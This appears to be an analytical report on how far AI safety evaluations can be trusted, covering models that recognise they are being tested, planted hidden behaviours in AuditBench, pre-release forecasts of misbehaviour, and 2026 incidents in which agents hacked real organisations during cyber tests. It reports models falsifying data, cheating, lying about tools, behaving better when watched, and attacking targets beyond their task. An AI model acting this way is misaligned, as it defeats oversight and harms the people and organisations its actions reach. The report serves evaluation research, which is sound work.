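GPT-5.2 could identify almost every test when asked, but it mentioned being tested much less often while working. Its success when asked may exaggerate how much it noticed at the time, because the copy doing the classifying saw the whole conversation and had been told to look for signs of a test. Counting only what it mentioned while working may give too low a figure. There is more reason to doubt such counts for Astra, because OpenAI reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor and reveals less incriminating information in it.

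Awareness can also make behaviour worse, because a model that believes its surroundings are fake may see no harm in an attack. AISI found that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it rightly concludes that the targets are simulated, its 60 attacks are much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But AISI also points out that in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted.

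### A safer model or a more recognisable test?

Astra misbehaved less than GPT-5.6 Sol on most of the tests in its system card. If Astra also recognises tests more often, some of the improvement may be an illusion. A simple calculation shows how much recognition would be needed to explain it. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves at rate u when it doesn't. If it recognises a share a of the runs, the evaluator will observe

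observed rate = (1 − a) × u

OpenAI reran 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks with both models, using another model to simulate the tools' responses. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a fall of 53%. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, and Sol's in 2.8%. The formula corrects the counts to about 38 flags for Astra and 75 for Sol, which is still a fall of 50%. Recognition alone could explain the whole difference only if Astra had recognised about 55% of the tasks as tests, nearly six times the share found in its reasoning.

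OpenAI ran its own check, which left out every task in which either model showed awareness of being tested. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The check can't exclude tasks in which a model was aware but didn't show it, and the remaining tasks may differ from the excluded ones in other ways. But OpenAI also asked Sol to pick the real conversation from pairs of real and simulated ones, and Sol chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Astra therefore seems likely to really be safer than Sol on this kind of work.

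Results from tests that people write by hand are harder to interpret. In Apollo's labelling task, Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, while Astra did so in 0.17%. By the same formula, awareness could explain the whole fall only if Astra recognised more than 99% of its runs as tests. Across Apollo's tests, it expressed awareness in only 41 to 51% of runs. But GPT-5.2 could identify nearly all traditional tests when asked, so recognition on that scale is possible. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

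An evaluator can learn more by running the same model on a changed test. If an old model misbehaves more often once the obvious signs of a test are gone, the old test understated the problem. Running both the old and the new model on both versions of the test then shows whether the new model still does better on the revised one. New scenarios alone aren't enough, because a model can recognise a test it has never seen. OpenAI built one of its tests after Astra's training had ended, so Astra couldn't have trained on it but could still have recognised it as a test.

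### Planting a flaw for the test to find

When nobody knows whether a model has a hidden flaw, researchers can't tell whether a test has missed one, but they can train a known flaw into a model and see whether the test finds it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country, and trained it further to make it less likely to disclose that behaviour. An AI investigator built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then listed ten guesses about its behaviour. The attempt counted as a success if a language model judged any of the guesses correct.

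In *AuditBench*, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary chat. The best added tool, which had another model write many passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a flaw, and that an audit finds 58% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. A clean audit then lowers the chance of a flaw to about 4.5%, or to about 6.7% if the audit finds only 35.5% of flaws. Real audits do raise false alarms, and *AuditBench* success rates don't measure them, because the investigator has to make ten guesses whatever it finds.

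The success rate also depends on how the researchers planted the flaw. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in 83 to 87% of attempts on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. Flaws can also arise by accident in ordinary training. Nobody knows which kind of planted flaw these would resemble, so none of these percentages is a reliable estimate of the chance of catching one.

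Planted flaws can still help researchers compare an old test with a proposed replacement. When the investigator was given transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program, its overall success rate was 30.9%, lower than with chat alone. It identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17 with chat alone, but identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60. An evaluator who kept only chat because of its better average would miss more cases of deference.

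The planted flaw also needs checking, because an audit that misses it may not be at fault if the flaw is barely present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model, Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all 56 of their Llama models showed the planted behaviour more strongly than the original model did, but this is a much lower standard.

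### Forecasting misbehaviour before release

Milder kinds of misbehaviour are common enough for a developer to count after release. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, used this to check forecasts. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. The share of bad responses was their forecast of the rate after release. For GPT-5.4, they tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. This table gives the rates for five of them, per 100,000 responses:

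| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first three forecasts were good, and the last two were in the wrong direction. The calculator forecast was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error of the 20. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they may be able to fix.

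Across three releases, the simulation's forecasts were better than Challenging Prompts at predicting whether a kind of disallowed content would become more or less common. When the real rate changed by at least half, they got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for Challenging Prompts. But for GPT-5.4, simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, though its average score was slightly worse. It was more accurate mainly where rates changed, in 8 of 11 such cases. The study therefore gives some evidence of incremental validity for detecting changes, but none for predicting the full set of rates.

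Williams and colleagues froze these forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the data from its use. This prevented them from fitting the forecasts to the outcomes, although they later corrected some errors in the comparison figures. The same AI graders judged both the simulated and the real responses. If the graders consistently miss some kind of deception, the forecast and the measured outcome can agree while both are too low.

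Tests can still miss rare behaviour. With about 700,000 conversations, the researchers could expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 29 conversations per million. This limit is nearly seven times 3/n because they assumed that their audit would notice a new kind only after ten cases, and they allowed for as many as ten new kinds. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

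A developer can also spoil the check by retraining the model after a forecast of a high rate, because the later rate then belongs to a different model. It can deal with this by publishing a new forecast for the version it releases. But a developer will never release a model to test a forecast of catastrophe, so these checks support forecasts of common misbehaviour much better than forecasts of the worst harms.

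### What incidents revealed about earlier tests

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber test. Anthropic reported similar behaviour by its own models, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*. AISI's *Incident Report* then described 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during AISI's own cyber tests in late July. These occurred in 10 of 122 runs, nine with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one with GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm.

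Earlier tests had given some warning. AISI had already reported that every model it had tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked. METR had caught Sol cheating unusually often. The tests had correctly detected that models would go beyond their assigned task, but evaluators did not infer that agents would try to deceive outsiders. AISI says it did not anticipate the extent and severity of what happened. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

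The incidents show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is in ordinary use. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and the programmer Willison considers the outcome entirely unsurprising under those conditions. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable by legitimate means. The mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents acted the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed.

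Comparing the models is also difficult. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), but the runs were not independent because one agent left accounts and other material that later agents found and used. The five models with no recorded incidents had 44 runs in total, about nine each. A model with nine clean runs could still have a true rate of 28%, so these results are not good evidence that those models are safer than Mythos 5.

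A lack of reported incidents before July is weak evidence too. AISI found its own only because general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and it is now checking past evaluations for behaviour it may have missed.

Both OpenAI and AISI have built new tests in response. OpenAI added a forbidden target to some of the hardest tasks in the test its agents had been taking. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol attacked the target in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did, so the test can detect this behaviour in at least one model. But OpenAI warns that Astra's result does not establish that it would respect every limit, since the test covers only two planted services.

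In AISI's simulation, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. AISI reported in September that Astra does this more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two tests therefore give conflicting results on whether Astra is an improvement, although similar recent incidents prompted both. Astra may have learned in training to avoid shortcuts like the one in OpenAI's test, or it may have shown less restraint in AISI's test because it identified the targets as probably fake. To find out, evaluators could run Astra and Sol through versions of both tests that differ in one feature at a time, starting with how real the targets look.
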